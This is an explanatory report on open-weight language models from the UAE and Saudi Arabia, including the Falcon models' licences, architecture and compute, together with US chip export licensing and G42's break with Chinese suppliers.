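# Open-weight AI models from the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and what US chip conditions require of them

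## The Gulf developers and how US export licences reach them

State-backed developers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia build large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and publish many of them for anyone to download. They depend heavily on American chips, and the US government uses export licences to decide who in the Gulf may have the most capable ones. Can it also use these hardware licences to decide which models are published?

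Both governments want income from AI to replace income from oil. The UAE aims for AI to supply 20% of its non-oil economy by 2031, according to Digital Watch's *UAE university bets on AI to secure global talent*. The two states have capital and energy for data centres, but neither makes advanced chips. Chinese companies sell equipment and cloud services in the region and publish capable models of their own, so American officials worry about where the chips, or access to them, might end up.

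### The institutions in the UAE

The Emirati developers are all in Abu Dhabi, the capital and the emirate with most of the country's oil. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre, makes the Falcon models. According to TII's *Falcon Team* page, it belongs to the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council, which oversees technology research in the UAE. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed chairs Advanced Technology Research Council board meeting* (2024) reports that Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, chaired the meeting and approved three new ventures for the council's commercial arm.

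Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) is a state-backed graduate university. Its Institute of Foundation Models makes the K2 models and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The university launched the institute in October 2023 (MBZUAI, *Innovation accelerated*, 2023), though it now gives May 2025 as the founding date.

G42 is the largest company in this group. Its subsidiary Core42 runs cloud and computing services. Another subsidiary, Inception, builds models, including the Arabic-English Jais line, which it developed with MBZUAI and the American chip maker Cerebras. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president. Microsoft is a minority shareholder, and its president, Brad Smith, sits on G42's board, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed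 chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. The US private equity firm Silver Lake also has a minority stake in G42, according to MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*. G42 owns a majority of Khazna, one of the region's largest data centre operators.

MGX, an investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, buys stakes across the AI industry and publishes no models. Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026) reported that MGX co-led a $122 billion funding round for the American developer OpenAI, its fifth follow-on investment in the company. Sheikh Tahnoon therefore chairs both a company whose subsidiary publishes open models and a fund with a large stake in OpenAI, which keeps its leading models closed.

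These bodies are legally separate, but their leadership overlaps. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which sets policy on AI research and investment in the emirate. As chair, he appointed MBZUAI's nine trustees, who are listed in the university's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025). Four of them also sit on G42's board, including G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and the trustees' chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak. A fifth trustee, Lisa Su, runs the American chip maker AMD. The shared directors make it very likely that MBZUAI would hear of a serious American complaint to G42, though they do not prove that the university and the company make decisions together. TII is under its own council and has weaker ties to this group.

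### The institutions in Saudi Arabia

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) is a government body created by royal decree in August 2019. It answers directly to the prime minister and has sole responsibility for national data, according to Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is both prime minister and chairman of SDAIA's board, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Lists ALLaM 7B Arabic Language Model on Hugging Face*. SDAIA developed the ALLaM models, whose main language is Arabic, and put a version on Hugging Face, the American website where most developers of open models post them.

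Humain is the commercial counterpart, and ALLaM is now part of its business. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched the company on 12 May 2025, the week of President Trump's visit. The crown prince chairs both the fund and the company, according to *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse*, the announcement that OMalia (2025) circulated in the United States for PIF's communications firm. In November 2026 the state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain, leaving PIF with 51% (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026). Aramco is adding about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and digital assets (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026).

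Humain plans to have 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030, and its partners include the American chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. It is also preparing for a possible sale of shares to the public, though Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) found no fixed date or size for the offering. Humain therefore has a great deal to lose if it is refused a chip licence. A single person, its chairman, can weigh that loss against everything else the Saudi state wants from AI, including relations with China.

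### Degrees of openness

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that turn an input into an output. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can monitor how customers use the model, change it or cut off their access.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of that control, since anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot recall those copies, even if it stops offering the file. It may still attach a restrictive licence that, for example, forbids certain uses, demands royalties above some level of revenue or requires permission before another company sells access to the model. TII has used licences of this kind. Such terms matter much less to users the developer cannot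 identify than to a company with lawyers and a reputation.

Apache 2.0, a standard software licence from the Apache Software Foundation, removes nearly all of these limits. Users may modify the model, build products on it and sell them without paying. They must keep the copyright and licence notices and mark the files they changed, and they lose the patent rights the licence grants if they sue claiming that the work infringes a patent. The terms are the same for users of every nationality, so a laboratory in Shenzhen has the same rights as one in Riyadh.

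A fully open model comes with its training data, code and method as well as its weights. MBZUAI (2026) launched the K2 Horizon models on these terms and said that most releases described as open "stop at publishing weights". Outsiders who have only the weights can run and adapt a model, but they must largely trust the developer's account of how it was made. If they also have the data and code, they can check whether the developer built on someone else's base model (a pre-trained model from which another is developed) and, with enough computing power, repeat the training.

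Anyone who downloads the largest K2 Horizon model still needs a server full of AI chips, or an account with somebody who owns one, to run it, so export law becomes relevant again. The model has 375 billion parameters, or weights. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights alone fill 750 gigabytes of memory, more than nine 80-gigabyte chips can hold. Compressed versions need less, and the smallest model in the same release can run on a watch.

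### How a chip licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The rules cover the first export of a controlled item, its reexport from one foreign country to another, and its transfer to a new user or use within the same country, so an American chip in Abu Dhabi remains under US jurisdiction after the sale.

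An exporter begins with the item. The most capable AI chips have the classification 3A090, and computers containing them 4A090. In October 2023 BIS drew the main line using a measure it calls total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's score is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform in theory. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and the bit length is the size of the numbers. A score of 4,800 or more puts a chip in the top category, 3A090.a, and some smaller chips also qualify because of their high performance per square millimetre. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, with multiplications and additions already counted separately. Its score is therefore about 989 × 16, or 15,800, more than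 three times the threshold.

Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, with close partners in the A groups and countries of concern in the D groups: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for US arms embargoes. China is in all three. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, as was the UAE until BIS moved it to the partner group A:5 in July 2026. The rules require a licence to send chips in the top category to any country, but BIS enforces this for only some destinations, as it explained in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. These are countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6, plus the UAE, which still faces the requirement despite its move to A:5, with exceptions for approved recipients. BIS also enforces the requirement for any company with its headquarters or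 ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates. The London office of a Chinese firm therefore needs a licence for chips that a British firm in London can buy without one.

That last rule concerns the end user, the party that will operate the chips. The exporter has to identify this party as well as the buyer, because a harmless buyer may be acting for somebody else. Part 744 of the EAR adds restrictions on particular uses and users, such as weapons programmes and companies on the Entity List, a US register of foreign parties that need a licence for goods others can buy freely. These restrictions apply even to a recipient that BIS has otherwise approved. A recipient's legal form can also matter. When BIS gave UAE government agencies access to advanced chips without individual licences, it excluded state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors and grantees.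 It may take a lawyer to establish whether a government research centre or a state-backed university is excluded.

If an exporter needs a licence and no licence exception (a standing permission for shipments that meet set terms) is available, it applies to BIS. The applicant is usually the seller, such as Nvidia or a server manufacturer, and the application names the Gulf company as the recipient. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and can approve the application, approve it with conditions or refuse it. Conditions may require the recipient to report where the chips are, secure the building, screen its customers or keep certain parties away from the machines. They can go beyond the general rules, so in principle they could cover models, although the EAR do not control published weights.

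If somebody breaks a licence condition, BIS can suspend or revoke the licence and bar the offender from taking part in US exports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which underlies these powers, also allows civil penalties of up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the maximum for a billion-dollar server order would be $2 billion. Wilful violations can bring criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. However, collecting a fine from a foreign state's company is difficult, and revoking a licence does not disable chips already delivered. Blocking future shipments is a more credible threat, because AI chips age within a few years and a developer that loses access to new ones falls behind even if it keeps all its existing machines.

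### Why renting is different

A developer can also train a model without importing any chips, by renting time on a cloud provider's machines and sending its data and code over the internet. TII has used Amazon's cloud service this way for its Falcon models, which were "trained on AWS infrastructure".

The EAR treat renting chips differently from exporting them because their licence requirements apply to the movement of items, and a rented chip does not move to the customer. Since a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS has treated providing computing capacity as a service as not in itself subject to these requirements. A Gulf developer would need a chip licence to install machines in Riyadh but does not need one to rent the same machines in Virginia, and no licence conditions follow from the rental.

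A Chinese company could also rent chips in the Gulf that it cannot buy. End-use rules close part of this gap. In May 2025 BIS warned that a provider may need a licence if it knows that a Chinese customer will use the computing power to train a model for weapons or military intelligence. Licence conditions can close more of the gap, because BIS can require a data centre's owner to agree to screen remote customers before it receives the hardware. Such a condition governs who uses the machines, but whether it also affects what a permitted user later publishes is a separate question.

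### Two rival answers

One answer to the opening question is that chip conditions constrain release policy, meaning a developer's decisions on whether, when and under what licence to publish its weights. They might do so explicitly, through a clause about models in an export licence or an agreement between governments, or by making developers cautious. A developer waiting for its next shipment has reason to avoid anything that could annoy the officials who approve it, including releasing a model built on Chinese work. Peng Xiao of G42 described the choice between the United States and China in December 2023, saying, "We cannot work with both sides" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

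If this answer is right, we would expect agreements and export licences to contain duties about weights, or at least about the origin of models. We would also expect developers to tighten their model licences or hold back their strongest models around the time of a chip approval, and to drop Chinese base models even where these are the best available. Developers that depend most on licensed hardware would be more careful than those that rent, and a developer that ignored American wishes would have a shipment delayed or refused.

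The rival answer is that the conditions let the developers hedge by keeping working ties with both the US and China, so that they depend on neither. On this view, Washington protects buildings, hardware and customer lists, while the developers make decisions about models for their own reasons, such as prestige, recruitment and the spread of Arabic-language AI. They can keep Chinese equipment out of their American data centres and still download a Chinese model, since that requires no deal with a Chinese supplier. If this is right, the agreements should contain detailed duties about chips and little or nothing about publishing models. The developers should also keep releasing open models after the approvals, including some built on Chinese base models, and still receive more chips.

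More openness in Abu Dhabi could be a sign of independence from the United States or of closeness to it. American chip companies gain when more people run open models, and in July 2026 G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia had started. Peng Xiao called frontier open models "essential" at the time (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). A move away from Chinese base models is ambiguous too, because a university may want to document every step of its own training. The order of events and the wording of the conditions are better evidence, but US law keeps most information about individual export licences confidential, so a clause missing from a public document may still exist in a private one.

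## Falcon: Abu Dhabi's first open models, 2023 to 2026

TII has released open models for longer than any other Gulf developer. It began developing its training software in August 2022 and published Falcon 40B in May 2023, five months before the October 2023 rules restricted advanced chip exports to the UAE. Since then it has rewritten its licence several times, adopted a new model design and moved from a 180-billion-parameter model to much smaller ones. If chip controls shape what Gulf developers publish, the effect should be visible in these decisions.

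### The first models and their web data

The first Falcon models had 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that TII trained Falcon 40B on one trillion tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads, using 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips. It trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 A100s. TII rented the chips from Amazon's cloud, choosing the cheaper version of the A100, with 40 gigabytes of memory. It wrote its own software to cope with the slow connections between the rented machines.

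The team ranked Falcon 180B among the world's three best language models, along with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large, based on its own tests. No later Falcon model has had a plausible claim to rank that high.

Most of the training text came from RefinedWeb, a dataset that TII built with the French company LightOn. Developers then generally believed that a good model needed curated sources such as books and academic papers. But a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 needed about 3.5 trillion tokens for efficient training, ten times as many as the largest public English datasets held. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) tested whether carefully filtered ordinary web pages could make up the shortfall.

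To build a training dataset, Falcon's developers started with Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their software discarded pages from a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, extracted the main text from the rest and dropped whatever it could not confidently identify as English. This left 48% of the documents. Rules against repetition and machine-generated spam, plus a filter for stray menus and buttons, cut the share to 23%. The software then removed near-identical documents and repeated passages, leaving little more than a tenth.

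About five trillion tokens remained. Small models trained only on this text did better than models trained on The Pile, a widely used curated collection. TII still mixed in some curated material. According to *Falcon Ascends*, RefinedWeb supplied 820 billion of Falcon 40B's trillion tokens, and the rest included books, code and online conversations. TII published 600 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, so outsiders could inspect part of the data, but the models were not fully open. The English filter also removed all the Arabic, and Abu Dhabi's first well-known model was meant more to raise its international standing than to serve Arabic speakers.

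### From royalties to the current Falcon licence

TII (2023) first released Falcon 7B and 40B under a licence that let anyone download and modify the models, but a company that expected revenue from them had to apply for permission. TII would then set a royalty, 10% by default, on any revenue above $1 million a year from using the models. At the default rate, a company earning $3 million in a year from a Falcon product would have owed $200,000. The licence also treated models trained on Falcon's outputs as derivative works, so the same terms covered them.

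These terms lasted less than a month. On 31 May 2023, TII announced in *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) that it was switching the model to Apache 2.0, which removed both the royalty and the need for permission. TII said it was responding to "global demand for inclusive access to AI". It probably also saw that developers would avoid a model with a royalty when others were free. American chip policy is an unlikely cause, since the October restrictions were still months away.

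Falcon 180B came out in September 2023 under a new TII licence that required no royalty for ordinary use but restricted "hosting use" (TII, 2024). A company could build the model into its own application, but it needed a separate licence from TII to sell other developers direct access to the model or a service for fine-tuning it. This restriction mattered because the model typically needed eight A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so many developers could only have used it through a cloud host.

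Open Future objected in *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* that these terms broke the open-source standard. It also found TII's description of the model as "open access" confusing, because the phrase normally refers to academic publishing.

The hosting clause restricted companies that might resell the model, whatever their nationality. It is easier to explain as protection for a hosting business that TII hoped to run or license than as a response to American pressure. Because it appeared a month before the new chip rules, it is the nearest thing in Falcon's history to a tightening under that pressure, but it did not prevent a Chinese laboratory from downloading the weights and using them in its own products.

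TII dropped the clause with Falcon 2 in May 2024 and did not restore it for Falcon Mamba that August. In December 2024 it wrote a general Falcon licence that it can apply to any model. The licence allows commercial use free of charge. Anyone who redistributes a model must keep the legal notices, mark changed files and credit TII in public statements about a modified version.

They must also bind their own users to TII's acceptable use policy. TII can change this policy and users must follow the latest version, so it could forbid a use it now permits, even though the copyright licence is irrevocable. Apache 2.0 has no such terms. Open Future's objection is therefore still partly valid, although TII calls the current models open source.

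None of these licences excludes users by country. TII's terms became looser than those for Falcon 180B after the United States restricted chip exports to the UAE. If the chip rules were making TII cautious, we would expect stricter terms.

### Mamba and the hybrid design

In 2023 Almazrouei and colleagues ruled out state-space models, an alternative to the Transformer design that most language models use, because nobody had proved them at scale, but TII trained one a year later. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. To do this they store two sets of numbers, keys and values, for every token they have already read, so their memory use grows with the length of the text.

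This store can become large in Falcon 2, an 11-billion-parameter Transformer. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) lists eight key-value heads per layer, each 128 numbers wide, so the model stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, a 256,000-token document would take up about a gigabyte per layer.

Mamba, the state-space design that TII adopted, replaces this growing store with a state of fixed size. In simplified form, the model updates it at each token *t*:

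h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the incoming information, h_t the state and y_t the output. A_t controls how much of the old state the model keeps, B_t what it adds to the state and C_t what it reads out. In Falcon Mamba 7B, the state has 8,192 × 16, or about 131,000, numbers per layer, regardless of the text's length. At two bytes each, that is roughly a quarter of a megabyte per layer. Memory use and the time per new token therefore stay constant as the model writes. A long prompt can still take a lot of memory if the software processes it all at once, but processing it in sequence can avoid this.

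TII trained Falcon Mamba on 5.8 trillion tokens, mostly with 256 H100s. In *Falcon Mamba*, Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024) report an average of 64.1% on six standard benchmarks, against 64.3% for the larger Falcon 2 and 62.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Because its state has a fixed size, the model must compress what it has read and may lose details. Earlier studies had found pure Mamba models weaker than Transformers at copying text and at learning from examples in a prompt.

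Falcon-H1, launched in May 2025, runs attention and Mamba side by side in each block and merges their outputs. Attention still needs a store that grows with the length of the text, so the hybrid saves less memory than pure Mamba, but it can look back at exact earlier words. *Falcon-H1* (Zuo, 2025) reports support for 18 languages and texts of up to 256,000 tokens.

The design also increases speed. Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) reports a speed of up to 1,500 tokens per second per chip for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version when it handles 64 requests at once. That is nearly twice the speed of Qwen3-8B, a similarly sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

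TII chose a hybrid design early, but hybrids are no longer unusual, and Alibaba, one of the main Chinese developers, now takes the same broad approach. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) compares a small Falcon-H1 with Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which combines six layers of ordinary attention with 18 layers of a linear form that needs less computation.

### Why the models became smaller

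The fall in size after Falcon 180B fits the dates of the chip restrictions well. A model's size is a poor guide to the chips used in training it, however, because a developer can train a small model on far more text. A common estimate of the total arithmetic is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six counts two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the parameters should change. For Falcon 180B this gives 3.8 × 10²⁴, which matches the computing total that Almazrouei and colleagues reported. It is about 4% of the 10²⁶ operations that the January 2025 US rule on model weights used as its threshold.

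| Release | Date | Largest model (parameters) | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | May 2023 | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | Royalty licence, then Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | TII licence with hosting limit |
| Falcon 2 | May 2024 | 11 billion | 5 trillion | 3.3 × 10²³ | TII licence without hosting limit |
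| Falcon Mamba | August 2024 | 7.3 billion | 5.8 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | TII licence without hosting limit |
| Falcon 3 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 14 trillion, then 2 trillion | 7 × 10²³ | General Falcon licence |
| Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | 34 billion | up to 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | General Falcon licence |

Falcon 3 has two token figures because TII first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, then enlarged it to 10 billion parameters and trained it on 2 trillion more tokens. The Falcon-H1 figure comes from Learnopoly's *The Falcon LLM team publishes a Falcon -H1 technical report*. The estimate assumes that TII trained the largest model on all 18 trillion tokens.

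If so, Falcon-H1 34B took about as much computation to train as Falcon 180B, despite having less than a fifth of the parameters. The 256 H100s TII used for Falcon Mamba would not have been enough. At 40% of their theoretical speed, they would have needed about 14 months to train the largest model alone. By early 2025 TII very probably had access to many more chips, whether in Abu Dhabi or rented abroad. A chip shortage may have limited TII in 2024, when its training runs used about a tenth as much computation as Falcon 180B's, but it cannot explain why TII later used its computing power on a 34-billion-parameter model.

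Cost better explains that choice. A developer pays for training once, but a larger model makes every answer more expensive. Almazrouei and colleagues had already given this reason for training on more text, and they noted that Falcon 7B could run on an Apple laptop chip while Falcon 180B needed a dedicated server. A small model also suits an institute that wants many people to use its work but does not run a large cloud business.

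TII also had a strategic reason. It could no longer expect to match the largest developers, but it could still claim first place among small models and Arabic models. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, ten times as many as TII used for Falcon 180B.

Chip controls may have contributed to that gap by making it harder to build a very large cluster in Abu Dhabi, but they did not keep every institution there to small models. MBZUAI released its 375-billion-parameter K2 Horizon in September 2026 (Combs, *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, 2026). TII's future chip supply may depend on its legal form, because the July 2026 US rule favours government agencies over state-owned corporations and TII's licences name it as a limited liability company.

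### The 2026 models and their results

TII announced two additions to the Falcon-H1 family on 5 January 2026. One, Falcon H1R 7B, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training on top of Falcon-H1 7B. TII first trained the model on 3.1 million examples, many with long worked solutions, using 256 H100s. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and learns from the attempts that score well. The first stage produced most of the improvement.

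TII has always built Falcon on its own base models, not Chinese ones. For the second stage of training, though, it used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and its software included verl, an open-source library that originated at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Both are free to use, so conditions on chip purchases would not normally affect them.

Falcon H1R scored 88.1% on the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and 83.1% on the 2025 questions. It scored 68.6% on the programming test LiveCodeBench v6, but only 36.3% on AMO-Bench, a harder mathematics test. Aletihad reported that Apriel 1.5, a model from the American company ServiceNow with twice as many parameters, scored 86.2% on AIME 2024. Falcon H1R reached 96.7% on AIME 2025 with a method that generates many solutions in parallel and abandons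 those in which the model has low confidence. The model used 38% fewer tokens than a similar-sized model DeepSeek made from Qwen3.

These results are strong for 7 billion parameters. But TII chose the comparisons, mostly with small and medium-sized models from 2025, and the results don't put Falcon among the best open models of late 2026, which are far larger. The leading ones are Chinese. In May 2023 TII held first place on Hugging Face's general ranking of open models, but in 2026 it claimed that the first four Falcon generations had led "in their respective categories".

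Falcon has a better claim to lead in Arabic. For Falcon-H1 Arabic, TII trained models of 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters on about 300 billion more tokens, split almost equally among Arabic, English and other languages. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *TII's Latest Falcon-H1 Tops the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard* reports average scores on the leaderboard of 61.87% for the smallest model, 71.47% for the middle one and 75.36% for the largest. According to TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026), the largest beat Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the 7-billion-parameter model beat both Qwen3-8B and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM 7B.

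The extra size helped less with local knowledge. The 34-billion-parameter model scored about 53% on a test of Arabic dialects, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter one, and both scored close to 80% on Arab culture. TII ran these evaluations itself using slightly different software from the leaderboard's, but said this typically changed scores by less than one point.

TII's next releases, in October 2026, were narrower still. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) reported three: Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect; Falcon ASR, a 1.6-billion-parameter speech recognition model; and a model that reads Arabic text in images. Falcon-Emirati is built on Falcon-H1 Arabic and scored 84.83% on Alyah, TII's own test of Emirati dialect and culture, introduced in January.

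TII said Falcon-Emirati would be available through Falcon Chat, its online service. The Falcon mobile app's terms let TII suspend users without notice and forbid users from building competing services with the app.

### Why TII says it publishes

TII has given several reasons for openness, and its emphasis has changed. In 2023 Almazrouei and colleagues wanted to support open science at a time when leading developers were publishing little about their methods. In its royalty announcement that May, TII also presented free access as a way to strengthen the UAE's position as a global AI leader.

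By January 2026 Faisal Al Bannai, secretary-general of the council that oversees TII, was linking open models to economic growth and "long-term technological resilience". In October he went further, saying that having these capabilities in the UAE gave the country real freedom to develop them and set its own priorities. TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, spoke of sovereign AI that understands how Emiratis talk.

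A government can own a model and keep the weights private, so sovereignty is a good reason to build a model at home but a weak reason to publish it. Prestige and the wish for outside users explain publication better. They also fit the licence history. TII dropped first its royalty and later its hosting limit, and both terms would have discouraged the companies most likely to spread the model.

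## G42's break with Chinese suppliers, 2023 to 2024

G42 is a more direct test than TII because the US government negotiated with it over its ties to China. During 2023 and 2024, G42 gave up Chinese equipment and shareholdings to keep its access to American technology. Its subsidiary Inception released several versions of Jais in those years, so we can compare the releases before and after the deal.

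### The chip restrictions reach the Gulf

In a filing dated 28 August 2023, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed licences to sell some A100 and H100 chips to certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East" (Fox Business, *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips*). The government had told Nvidia of the requirement in the quarter that ended on 30 July. BIS can impose such a requirement by writing to a single company, without publishing a rule, so Gulf buyers had no public text to consult.

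Nvidia did not name the countries or give a reason. When the government restricted other sales a year earlier, Nvidia said officials wanted to keep its products from reaching the Chinese military, according to Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries*. Nvidia's rival AMD reportedly received a similar letter about the Middle East.

In October 2023 BIS put the licence requirement into its general rules and extended it to more than 40 countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The rule did not ban sales to the Gulf, but each large order now needed Washington's approval. Nvidia had little reason to fight the rule, because it depended much less on Gulf buyers than they did on its chips. Fortune (2023) reported that China and the other affected markets had supplied about a quarter of Nvidia's data centre revenue, but that the company expected growth elsewhere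 to more than make up for the lost sales.

### What worried Washington

By 2023 G42 had Chinese partners in several fields. Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer, had supplied servers and other equipment for its data centres, and G42 owned about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, according to *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023). INSS (2024), an Israeli research institute, also lists the technology company Tencent, the drug maker Sinopharm and the genomics company BGI among G42's business contacts. American officials feared that advanced technology and Americans' genetic data could reach China through G42.

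The CIA sent an experienced officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether G42 could be trusted. He began by examining the company's leadership, partners and security practices, and later became a channel for telling Emirati officials what Washington wanted G42 to do, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

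Congress applied pressure more publicly. On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. He asked her to consider putting G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, including its research subsidiary, the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence. He also urged BIS to investigate whether Peng Xiao and G42 were using MBZUAI, among other partners, for illegal technology transfer. These requests threatened Inception and MBZUAI, two of the three organisations behind Jais.

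Gallagher relied mainly on corporate records and personal connections. He warned that American products were at "significant risk for diversion" but did not identify any chip that G42 had diverted. He also did not mention Jais or the publication of models.

G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government or military. It said that partnerships with Chinese companies were normal in the industry and that since 2022 it had followed a strategy of not engaging with them (Cabral, 2024, *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties*). That date is hard to accept because the Washington Institute, an American research organisation, found that G42 had begun another project with BGI in March 2023, and G42 itself later said that its relationship with Huawei ended in 2023.

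The most serious allegation became public only in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported on intelligence that American agencies had gathered in 2022. According to the report, G42 had given Huawei technology that China then used to extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* says the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. The Financial Times's sources did not establish whether G42 knew about the military use, and the transfer may not have broken any law.

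G42 called the claims "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", as quoted in The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). According to EnterpriseAM's *THIS MORNING* (2025), G42 also said its dealings with Huawei had covered only cloud services, and Huawei denied providing any technology for military use. G42's description is narrower than earlier accounts of Huawei supplying its servers.

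The intelligence remains secret, and commentators differ in how certain they are about it. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls, calls G42's involvement unconfirmed. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security FOR SALE*, a partisan report from 2026, says that the technology was American. If it was, the case would be much more serious under export law, but the other accounts do not say where the technology came from.

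The alleged transfer came before G42's deal with Washington. If it happened, it would help explain the American demands, but it would not show that G42 broke its promises. It also involved flight software, so a restriction on publishing language models would not have prevented it.

### What G42 gave up and who received it

G42 and BIS reached an understanding in 2023 that the company would reduce its presence in China or face potentially punitive measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the talks, and neither side has published a text. The threat was credible because BIS could have put G42 on the Entity List. Raimondo reportedly told senior Emirati officials, "one strike and you're out".

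In December 2023 Peng Xiao announced that G42 would phase out Huawei hardware. He said the company had to choose a side to keep its American partners. He also made the commercial argument that the Chinese companies were "not leaders in this domain". That judgement about AI was easier to defend in 2023 than it is today, when Chinese developers make the best open-weight models.

In February 2024, Xiao said that G42 had already divested all its Chinese investments and no longer needed any physical presence in China, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024). Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) reported that Gallagher welcomed the sale.

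Five months later Bloomberg (2024) found that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had taken over management of 42XFund, G42's China-focused fund. The fund held stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Lunate belongs to International Holding Company, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. His private investment firm, Royal Group, owns most of International Holding Company and is also G42's parent.

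So the investments left G42 but stayed in Abu Dhabi, within Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire. What G42 promised is not public, so it is unclear whether this broke the understanding. The transfer separates G42's managers from the Chinese companies, which helps somewhat if the concern is that staff with access to American chips might do favours for a business partner. It does little if Washington wanted Abu Dhabi's rulers to stop profiting from Chinese technology. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Lunate's role raised doubts about whether the deal served American goals. Some Pentagon officials already doubted that G42 would separate from China completely.

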